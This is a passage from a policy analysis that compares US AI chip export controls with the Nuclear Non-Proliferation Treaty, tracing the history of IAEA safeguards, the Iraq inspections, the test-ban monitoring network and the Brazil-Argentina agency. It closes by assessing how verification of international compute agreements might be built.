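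This part of the nuclear critique is the closest to the dispute over chips because it concerns civilian equipment and is directed at groups of suppliers that make rules for buyers who have no vote. Six months after Indonesia's delegation read out those words, the United States put Indonesia on its chip list.

### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

Article VI obliges members to negotiate on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline for results. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously interpreted this more strictly, as a duty to negotiate in good faith and conclude the negotiations. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

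The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have made some progress on disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the cuts were made by the United States and Russia around the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China is building up its arsenal.

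The members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, in 2022 and again in New York on 22 May 2026. The immediate cause in 2026 was the draft's statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

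The failure is therefore weak evidence that the five have broken their promise to disarm, but the changes to the draft are better evidence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first version and the last. The first version had included a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and a mention of a successor to New START.

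Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, including China, worked together despite their quarrels to remove commitments to specific action. China demands "equal rules for all countries" in AI, so it is awkward that it helped to weaken the privileged group's duties in the one treaty where it belongs to that group. When the conference's president tried to save at least an agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

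Brazil, which is also on the American chip list, said in a joint statement with Ireland and four other countries that they had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not. The treaty's members will meet to review it again in 2031.

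### Security and consent

Defenders of the treaty reply that non-nuclear states gave up the bomb for their own security, not as a favour to the five nuclear-weapon states. Brazil and Argentina each had a nuclear programme that worried the other in the 1970s and 1980s, and each is safer because its neighbour stopped. Thomas Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference, where members made the treaty permanent. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute that decision partly to a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security.

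Events in South Asia support the security argument. Pakistan tested its own weapons 17 days after India's first test of May 1998. Singh presents this as proof that India had been right about Pakistan's programme, but Pakistan's tests also left India facing a neighbour that had openly shown it had the bomb. The security argument gives Brazil a good reason to accept an unequal treaty, but it answers only part of the complaint because it doesn't give the five recognised nuclear powers a good reason to keep their weapons.

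The other standard reply is that the members consented. States were free to refuse, as India did. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, among them India, Brazil and France, as the IAEA recorded that year. Some abstainers later joined, including France in 1992 and Brazil in 1998. A member can also leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

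This consent is real but not wholly free. Article III forbids members to supply non-nuclear states with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards cover the material, so a country that refuses inspection has trouble building a civilian nuclear industry. Members adopted the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 without a vote, so Singh's description of it as forced on the international community is too strong. But the decision was part of a package that included promises on disarmament, and a country that feels cheated of those promises can't return to the original 25-year term.

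### The American voluntary offer

The United States answered the complaint about inspection more directly. In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would visit plants only in non-nuclear states. They feared that inspections would slow production and expose trade secrets to competitors.

On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States was not asking anyone to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. It would open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, calls the two offers instrumental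 in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the treaty.

The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980. The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible sites, and the agency could choose which to inspect. Inspectors had to follow the same procedures as in states without nuclear weapons, so an American fuel plant, once selected, was treated the same way as its Japanese competitor.

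The United States designates all its civilian nuclear facilities as eligible for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project in the Japanese city, but the agency has inspected few of them. In early 1981 it selected two power reactors and a fuel plant, and for most of the decade it rotated its inspections among a few others.

Critics also considered the offer weak for other reasons. The United States decides which sites are eligible and can remove one from the list if it acquires a national security role. It can also move nuclear material from an inspected site to one that inspectors can't enter. A non-nuclear state has no such freedom. The other nuclear-weapon states eventually made their own offers, and Hibbs notes in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) that those of France, Russia and China were even narrower.

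Hibbs attributes the small number of inspections mainly to cost. The American and British offers covered about as many facilities as all the non-nuclear states had together, so inspecting everything would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards work. A 1996 study estimated that covering all nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, would take 35,000 days of inspectors' time a year, when the agency was using 8,200. The benefit would have been small, because inspections are meant to detect illegal bomb-building, and there is none to detect in a state that may legally build bombs.

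The offer could not verify American restraint, because the treaty required none. It still worked, because the Japanese and European objection was about commercial disadvantage, and sharing some of the burden largely answered it. In the 1990s, when the IAEA was negotiating stronger inspection powers, non-nuclear states again pressed the United States to accept them voluntarily, and it again agreed, as the State Department's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* records.

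The United States has made no comparable offer on chips. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not apply to chips in American data centres, so a company in Johor could make nearly the same complaint as Japanese reactor operators made in 1967.

### Chip controls beside the treaty

The complaints about the NPT and the replies to them suggest five points on which to compare it with the American chip controls:

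| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | States chose to join, some under pressure | No treaty. Buyers accept terms of sale, and some governments cooperate |
| Benefits promised | Peaceful nuclear technology, under Article IV | None in general, though the Gulf states negotiated their own deals |
| Duties of the strong | To negotiate disarmament, under Article VI | None concerning America's own computing power |
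| Exit from the lower class | None without amending or leaving the treaty | Possible at any time, but Washington decides and has published no criteria |
| Neutral inspector | The IAEA | None. US officials do the checking |

The chip controls do worse on four of the five. Malaysia agreed to the NPT and can vote at its conferences, but it had no vote on the November 2026 rule. It also cannot rely on the rule staying the same. The United States cannot amend the NPT without a majority of its members, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the November rule into effect two months before the public comment deadline.

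The lack of anything like Article VI for chips may matter more than the five nuclear-weapon states' poor record of keeping that promise suggests. Even though the five have broken it, non-nuclear states have for decades been able to quote it to them, take the matter to an international court and demand reports on progress. Brazil has no similar text to quote about chips, because the United States has never promised to limit its own computing power or to share the benefits.

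The difference in inspectors also matters to the charge of surveillance. Under its agreement with the United States, the IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, apart from limited reports to its own board. The Non-Aligned complaint about leaks shows that such rules can fail. But an American official who visits a data centre in Johor works for a government with a direct interest in how much computing power other countries have, so an interested state gets the information even if nobody leaks it.

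The argument from mutual restraint is also weaker for chips. Brazil is clearly safer if Argentina has no bomb, but it gains little if Thailand needs a licence for H100s. A good argument for controls on dangerous uses would be that everyone benefits when criminals and hostile governments can't easily get large amounts of computing power. But the November rule mostly sorts customers by the nationality of their parent company, which protects Brazil only if it has the same enemies as America.

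### Where the analogy fails

In other respects the comparison is unfair to the United States. Indonesia, like the NPT's other non-nuclear members, promised to do without nuclear weapons, but it has made no such promise about advanced AI. The chip controls don't forbid it to design its own chips or train the most powerful model in the world. They do make both difficult, and not only by restricting US chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere without authorisation risked breaking US export law.

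The chip classes are also much less rigid than the NPT's. The three tiers of January 2025 lasted only until May, and the United States now licenses some sales to China that it used to refuse. India has waited more than fifty years to be recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and probably never will be, whereas Brazil could leave the chip list next month. Brazil could also be back on the list a month later, which is harder for a government to plan around than a permanent inequality. Still, "apartheid" is a poor word for a classification that changes this often.

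The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that chips are ordinary commercial goods. A data centre can serve hospitals, banks and weather forecasters, so chips have more in common with reactors and uranium than with warheads. The fair comparison is therefore with Article IV and the Non-Aligned complaint about export controls, rather than with Singh's complaint about who may have the bomb. This weakens the moral force of the word "apartheid" somewhat but strengthens the economic complaint, because most countries lose very little by not having nuclear weapons and could lose a good deal by not having computing power.

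Researchers have argued for years about the analogy between AI and nuclear governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The differences these works list include AI's many civilian uses, the leading role of private companies and the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Once somebody publishes a trained model, anyone can copy it, and nothing similar is true of uranium.

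Hatz concludes that the analogy is still useful, partly because it shows what is likely to fail. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from catching up.

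If that is right, the NPT's history is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI agreement would be fairer. The treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because it suited the two strongest states, and its inequality was part of the reason it suited them. A similar agreement between Washington and Beijing might end China's complaint but not Malaysia's or Brazil's. Hatz notes the same danger in proposals that rely on a "club" of advanced countries, because such a club could widen the gap between its members and everyone else.

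### The Secure Chips Agreement

The most detailed plan for an NPT for chips comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet certain safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

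Belfield would build the agreement in four stages, starting from the existing export controls. Members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then audit suppliers and data centres at random to check whether the chips were at their registered locations. Later chips would carry security features, possibly including location checks. In the last stage, members would withhold chips from states that stayed outside the agency.

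The threat would be serious because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them, and because there are few other places to buy them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. The plan's fairness therefore matters more, since a country that the members shut out would have almost nowhere else to buy chips.

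On paper, the agreement would address several of the complaints. States would choose to join, and a state that failed the safeguards could regain access by meeting them, which is a clearer way back than either the NPT or the November rule offers. Members, including the most powerful, would have to regulate their own largest training runs and stop any that were too risky. These duties would restrict what American companies do now, whereas Article VI of the NPT commits the nuclear powers to negotiate about their future conduct.

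Belfield concedes that critics might still say the agreement creates an unfair divide, as they say the NPT does. His main reply is that the existing controls are worse, because they cut China off completely while the agreement would give it a path to access. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that the United States licenses sales of the H200 to China without such an agreement.

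Other parts of the plan would revive the old complaint of discrimination. Belfield thinks the new agency would probably consist of US allies and leave China out, at least at first. Buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have to meet standards that a group of suppliers had written, which is what the Non-Aligned states dislike about nuclear export controls. Compliance would make a country eligible to buy chips but would not oblige anyone to sell them. One possible security feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed approval. China accused Nvidia, without producing evidence, of building something like that into the H20, and under this agreement it could become a standard feature.

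The members also seem unlikely to apply the rules to the United States. Belfield's plan builds on national rules such as the American executive order, in force when he wrote, that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American companies get most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, so if the United States failed the safeguards, the agreement, read literally, would require Taiwan to stop large shipments to America. Taiwan would be very unlikely to do so because it depends on the United States for its defence.

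Hatz describes a variant called "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a system for sharing the benefits. That gives more weight to the promise in Article IV. Belfield's agreement could move in the same direction if it guaranteed chips to every state that passed inspection and gave countries like Brazil and India a vote on the safeguards. But suppliers would then lose much of their freedom to decide who gets chips, and keeping that freedom is one of the main reasons they might want an agreement.

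## When one state's inspections became international ones, and when they did not

In the 1960s the United States let the IAEA take over inspections of the reactors and fuel that American suppliers had sent abroad, but it went on deciding who could buy them. Chip suppliers could in principle also hand over inspections and keep control of sales. Later experience of shared inspection in Iraq, the test-ban talks and South America helps explain why the nuclear handover worked and how easily it might have failed.

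### Inspection rights under Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect uranium from the nuclear powers and supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. He did not propose that it inspect anyone. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) points out that Eisenhower even recommended the plan as a way to avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection. American officials only gradually faced the problem that uranium sent abroad for a reactor could end up in a bomb.

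Without waiting for the new agency, the United States began signing bilateral agreements in 1955 that offered research reactors, and later power reactors, on condition that the buyer used them peacefully. The agreements let American officials review a reactor's design, demand its records and send inspectors, but gave the buyer no such rights in the United States.

Fischer, who took part in the negotiations, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the American delegation modelled its inspection proposals on these bilateral deals when diplomats drafted the IAEA's statute in 1956. Inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" connected with the material they were checking. The American rules therefore became international rules several years before the United States handed over any inspections.

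India led the opposition. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, objected to a clause that let the agency take custody of plutonium a country did not immediately need, because this would put the country in the power of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's board. India also argued that inspecting natural uranium would favour countries that had their own. It further objected that safeguards would follow the material through every later use, so a country that accepted help once would never be free of inspectors. The Osaka operator could make a similar complaint about obligations that follow a chip long after its sale. Several developing countries likened the whole safeguards scheme to neo-colonialism.

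France and Switzerland found a compromise on plutonium, but the inspection powers remained almost unchanged. India tried again in June 1958, proposing with Soviet support that the IAEA not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

The United States then weakened the IAEA. In November 1958 it signed an agreement that let EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. The American representative on the IAEA's board had warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but the State Department thought European unity mattered more. The decision also kept international inspectors out of West Germany, whose nuclear industry the Soviet Union distrusted most, so Moscow had little reason to help build the inspection system.

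### How the inspections changed hands

The legal transfer had four parts:

1. The bilateral agreement gave the United States the right to inspect the reactors and fuel it had supplied.
2. The IAEA's statute allowed the agency to apply safeguards to a bilateral arrangement if the parties asked it to.
3. The IAEA's board adopted standard procedures, in 1961 for smaller reactors and by early 1964 for reactors of any size, so that it did not have to negotiate new rules for every sale.
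4. The United States, the buyer and the IAEA signed a three-party agreement. The agency began to inspect the American-supplied items, and the United States suspended its own right to inspect them.

The United States suspended its right to inspect rather than giving it up, so it could send its own inspectors again if the agency stopped work. It also kept control over export licences and the power to cut off fuel, as it later did to India's Tarapur plant.

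Japan, which had suggested the idea in 1958, was the first to adopt it. On 23 September 1963 it signed an agreement that put all its American-supplied plants and fuel, including two large reactors and 11 smaller facilities, under IAEA safeguards. Argentina, Austria, the Philippines, South Africa and others followed within a few years. At a hearing in the mid-1960s on an amendment to Israel's agreement, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that six countries had agreed to such changes in the previous year.

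Fischer writes that every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to the switch to IAEA inspectors, because they preferred the American inspectors they knew. Those inspectors were usually friendly and easy-going, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Judging by the surveillance complaint about chips, one would expect buyers to prefer international inspectors. But a neutral inspectorate recruits from many countries, and a company in Johor that distrusts American officials might be no happier with a team of Americans, Chinese and Russians.

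The buyers gave way because many agreements were coming up for amendment and they still needed American fuel. Kennedy administration officials had debated from 1961 to 1963 whether to persuade or coerce them, and generally preferred persuasion. But a government that depends on its supplier can easily take persuasion as pressure. Washington made some effort to share the burden of inspection. In 1962 it invited the IAEA to inspect four American reactors, five years before President Johnson's broader offer, and in 1967 ten inspectors practised at a reprocessing plant in New York State.

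The United States had its own reasons for the transfer. Nuclear suppliers were competing for customers by relaxing their conditions, and Britain had sold power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on natural uranium. If every supplier used the IAEA's rules, none could win a sale by offering lighter inspections. Britain soon adopted the American policy.

The other major change was in the Soviet position. In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, told a surprised board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer attributes the reversal mainly to worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and regret over Soviet help for China's bomb may also have contributed. The IAEA's member states had endorsed the first safeguards rules by 43 votes to 19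 in 1960. They endorsed the extension to larger reactors by 57 to 4 in 1963 and approved a full revision unanimously in 1965. India did not oppose the board's decision to extend the rules to large reactors, perhaps because it was about to buy some from Canada and the United States.

### From single reactors to whole countries

In June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries, and six years later it had agreements covering 78 reactors in 32 countries. But the agreements applied only to particular plants and shipments, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another uninspected. The NPT closed this gap for its non-nuclear members.

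The IAEA's statute already allowed any state to ask the agency to inspect that state's own activities. Thailand had proposed this clause in 1956, and Fischer says it was obviously acting on American inspiration. Cynical delegates doubted that any sensible government would make such a request, but by the 1970s dozens were doing so because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required it.

Forty-eight countries took part in the committee that wrote the standard agreement in 1970 and 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed for wide access. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries wanted to protect their factories, and they won important limits. On routine visits, inspectors would go only to agreed "strategic points" and check nuclear material rather than equipment. In return, the industrial countries accepted that inspectors could take their own measurements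 rather than rely on a government's figures. EURATOM kept its inspectors, who would work alongside the IAEA's. As countries signed the new agreements, the older three-party ones were suspended.

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of a history of the IAEA, suggests that these limits may have been necessary to win international support but left the system with serious weaknesses. Iraq took advantage of those weaknesses at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited two research reactors, their fuel stores and a small fuel plant there, but on routine visits they had no right to enter the site's more than 80 other buildings, some of which housed work central to Iraq's secret bomb programme. The IAEA's board approved wider access only in May 1997, after a committee had spent 55 meetings on the text.

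### The Iraq commission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much stronger powers than the IAEA had under its usual agreements. The IAEA searched for nuclear weapons, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to accept both sets of inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and the sanctions on its oil exports would remain until it had disarmed.

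UNSCOM answered to the Security Council but depended on governments for much of its staff and equipment, including a U-2 spy plane flown by the United States. Iraq often seemed to know where inspectors were going and moved evidence before they arrived. From February 1996 an UNSCOM team therefore listened to Iraqi radio traffic with American-supplied scanners, according to a Boston Globe report reposted by Global Policy Forum. The commission's leaders knew about the eavesdropping, and finding out how Iraq hid its weapons was part of their job. The US government confirmed the operation in January 1999.

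A second operation was much harder to defend. UNSCOM used remote cameras to watch Iraqi sites, and in March 1999 Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence agencies had used the camera system as cover for espionage. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says that the technicians who installed the equipment hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House refused to comment. According to Musings on Iraq's *UN Inspectors and CIA Spying on Iraq* (2018), Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2001 that the United States had manipulated the inspections and used them to look for Saddam Hussein.

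Vest and Madsen (1999) argue that the revelations "ultimately killed" UNSCOM. The dates only partly support this claim. Iraq had been restricting inspections for months when the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and the main press reports came out afterwards. Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide, so it had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not they were spies. The revelations did make it almost impossible to send the same commission back, because they confirmed a charge Iraq had made for years and its opponents had dismissed.

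The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. The Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained, and Malaysia did too. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas governments had paid many of UNSCOM's. Governments could give the commission intelligence but were not supposed to get any in return. Susan Wright, a historian of biological weapons quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, thought UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, had to avoid both spying and the appearance of it.

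Iraq kept the new commission out for almost three years and admitted it in November 2002 under threat of invasion. The commission's inspectors made more than 700 visits in under four months and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. Their independence made the findings more credible, and later searches supported the findings. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003.

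### Sensors and inspections under the test ban

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, who began work in January 1994, had to decide whose evidence of a nuclear test to accept. Under the partial test ban of 1963, each power had monitored the others with its own satellites and sensors. That suited the United States and the Soviet Union but gave most countries no way to check an accusation.

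The new treaty created a global network of 321 monitoring stations. Seismic stations detect the shaking from underground explosions, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The data go to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with every member state that wants them, so a small country can examine the same seismic records as the United States.

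Part of this system was originally American. From 1995 scientists tested the method with a prototype data centre in Virginia, and the centre's software later moved to Vienna. In this case the United States handed over working technology as well as legal rights. It kept its own satellites and secret sensors, but other states no longer had to rely on the information it chose to share.

On-site inspections caused more trouble. If the network recorded a suspicious tremor, experts might need to visit the site, and the United States wanted states to be able to request a visit based on their own intelligence. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* names possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm to the end. India and Pakistan shared some of China's worries. In mid-1996, the Canadian diplomat moderating the inspection talks complained that many delegations were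 still "digging deeper trenches", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *CD/PV.738*.

The two sides also disagreed about what should happen after a request. The United States preferred an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, while China wanted the council to approve each one. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) follows China's approach, with its 30-vote rule, but admits states' own technical evidence. It adds several protections:

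- An inspection can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres.
- Nobody from the state that asked for the inspection can be on the team.
- The inspected state can shield sensitive places that have nothing to do with the treaty.
- The council can make a state pay for an inspection if its request was frivolous or abusive.

Arnett's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* calls China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy. But nobody has carried out a real inspection under these rules, because the treaty is not in force. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains that all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear capabilities must ratify it first. The United States and China have not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not even signed it.

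The sensors work anyway, and they detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, the only nuclear tests any country has announced since India's and Pakistan's in 1998. Governments probably found the sensors easier to accept because a seismometer in one country can detect an explosion in another, so nobody has to enter a laboratory or a military base. The recordings also have little commercial value.

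### The Brazilian-Argentine agency

Brazil and Argentina refused for decades to join the NPT, which both considered discriminatory, and each was developing uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. In the late 1980s their presidents began visiting each other's formerly secret plants. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that both complied.

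Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit each other's plants. The two governments supply the inspectors, who answer only to ABACC during a mission. Neither country had inspections before, so neither took over the other's. In December 1991 the two governments also signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that brought in international inspectors, and it took effect in 1994. Both governments had rejected inspection under an unequal treaty, but they first accepted it from each other as equals and later joined the NPT.

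Even so, Brazil fell out with the IAEA in 2004 over a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Brazil covered them and would not let IAEA inspectors see them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil said its design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which gave it a commercial advantage, and it worried that two hours' warning of a visit was too little time to hide them.

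A Brazilian diplomat quoted in *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* argued that inspectors did not need to see the machines because they could test the uranium going in and coming out. This is a reasonable method. A thousand kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 111 kg of reactor fuel at 4% and 889 kg of waste at 0.3%, the two together still contain 7.1 kg:

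(111 x 0.04) + (889 x 0.003) = 4.4 + 2.7 = 7.1

If less uranium came out than went in, inspectors would know that some was missing. But the measured amounts would still match if the operator fed in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and took the product out the same way. The IAEA therefore had good reason to want to see more than the declared entrance and exit.

Critics feared that Brazil's inspection terms would help other countries. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants. Brazil's foreign ministry replied that nobody had ever doubted the country's compliance, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note on uranium plant* (2004).

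Brazil and the IAEA settled late that year. *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), in Arms Control Today, reports that inspectors on an October visit saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not their other parts, and that the IAEA accepted an arrangement of this sort. The compromise was sensible because a hidden flow of uranium needs pipes, while Brazil's trade secret was in the bearings. The plant opened in May 2006. Brazil has still not accepted the IAEA's wider powers of 1997, so success with the joint agency did not lead it to accept every later demand.

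### Conditions for a transfer

| | American reactor inspections | Iraq commission | Test ban | Brazil and Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | US officials, then the IAEA | UNSCOM, with staff and equipment from governments | A shared sensor network, with inspectors to follow | Each country's experts in the other, with the IAEA |
| Authority | Bilateral deals, then three-party agreements | Security Council resolutions | A treaty not yet in force | A two-country treaty, then a four-party agreement |
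| What changed hands | The work of inspection, but not export licensing | Intelligence, which went to Washington | Data, software and methods | Nuclear accounts and access, in both directions |
| Who resisted | India, the Soviet Union until 1963, and most buyers | Iraq | China and others, over inspections | Brazil, over its centrifuges |
| Result | A lasting global system | Loss of access and a redesigned successor | Working sensors but no inspections | A lasting agency with limits on what inspectors see |

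A state can hand over its inspections only if somebody else is able to take them on. The United States could not have handed over its reactor inspections in 1955, because there was nobody to take them. The IAEA had existed for six years and had written standard rules before it took over the inspections in Japan. The test-ban scientists likewise had a working prototype before the treaty was finished.

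Inspected countries also need a benefit they can't easily get without inspection. Buyers in the 1960s got fuel and reactors, and Brazil and Argentina got reassurance about each other. Iraq was promised an end to sanctions, but American officials said openly in the 1990s that the sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein was in power, which weakened his reason to cooperate.

The powerful state must not use the shared inspectors to collect information for itself. The inspections in Iraq are the main evidence for this condition. Borrowing staff from governments does not by itself ruin an inspectorate, since ABACC also relies on experts from Argentina and Brazil. But those two countries inspect each other on the same terms, whereas Iraq could not inspect the United States.

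It helps greatly if the main rival has its own reason to want the system. Soviet fear of West Germany helped the IAEA more than years of American argument did. But China feared that test-ban inspections would be abused, and this led to a voting rule that makes them harder to start. Rules that protect industrial secrets also help, though they can leave much unseen, as the 80 buildings at Tuwaitha show.

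Equal treatment seems less essential than one might expect. The bilateral inspections and the NPT system that grew out of them both lasted, though they were openly unequal. The test ban treaty treats every member alike and has still not entered into force after thirty years. Brazil and Argentina are the best evidence that equality matters, because equal treatment let them accept inspections they had long refused. Still, unequal inspections may be workable even if they are unfair, particularly when the weaker side needs what the stronger side sells.

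Four cases can't prove any of this. All four concern weapons of mass destruction, and they are well known partly because they succeeded or failed so clearly. Only in the first did a state hand over inspections it was already carrying out abroad to an international body. Even in that case, several helpful changes came within about two years, including the Soviet reversal, the new IAEA rules and the renewal of American agreements, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

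Other cases complicate this list of conditions. American inspectors at Votkinsk had Russian consent, clear limits and Russian counterparts in Utah, but their work remained an arrangement between two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention created an international inspectorate without first taking over any one country's inspections. The condition about spying is the most likely to apply outside the nuclear field, because a government that finds a foreign antenna in a UN camera will look for one in the next device it has to admit, whatever is being inspected.

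## How US monitoring affects the chances of universal verification

The IAEA was ready to take over American reactor inspections in the 1960s, but no international agency is ready to take over American chip checks. What the United States does now in Johor and Osaka could still make a later agreement easier to reach, by leaving an agency with tested methods and a list of where the chips went, or harder, by convincing other governments that any such agency would spy for the United States.

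Universal verification would also have to check more than US monitoring does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates finding AI compute from checking that known compute isn't running a large training job. US monitoring does part of the first task and very little of the second. Both tasks matter because, under the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state shows it is complying by accounting for all its large-scale computing. If inspectors can't account for a tenth of a country's chips, its government could use those chips to cheat.

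### Methods, records and staff

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 checks and controls by how close they are to practical use. These seven matter most here:

| Check | How it works | Readiness | Does US monitoring develop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Officials visit and count | Usable now | Yes, through end-use checks |
| Customer identification | The operator finds out who owns its customers | Near-term | Yes, through the November 2026 rule |
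| Chip registry | A database lists chips and owners | Near-term | Only if the Chip Security Act passes |
| Location checks by software | Signal delay limits where a chip can be | Near-term | Mainly if the Act passes |
| Workload classification | Software recognises AI training from power use and network traffic | Usable now with cooperative operators | No |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research | No |
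| Proof of training | A developer shows mathematically how it trained a model | Needs research | No |

The United States is developing ways to find chips and identify their users, but not to learn what the chips compute. That limits both the surveillance a company in Johor has to accept and what a treaty would gain from this work. Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises training as another kind of computing.

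Ansari finds that the checks a treaty would need most are the least developed. One estimate he cites gives leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started in January 2027, a treaty could begin to rely on metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

US records may be more useful to a universal verification agency than US methods, because the records would be hard to recreate. An agency founded in 2030 would need to know what happened to chips sold in 2026, and by then some of the buyers will have closed or resold the chips. The agency could start with US licence files and the monthly reports from American-owned operators in the five listed countries.

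Other governments wouldn't have to take such a list on trust. Inspectors could choose serial numbers at random and visit the sites, which would expose false entries. Missing entries are harder to find, because the agency would need to compare the list with the factories' total output. But the United States has no duty to hand over any of this, and companies that gave it information for export licensing might object if it did.

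US monitoring would provide less of the trained staff that a universal system would need. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act would add about ten people to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Many more people at data centre companies are learning to trace who owns their customers, but they are learning American export law, and a treaty would have different rules.

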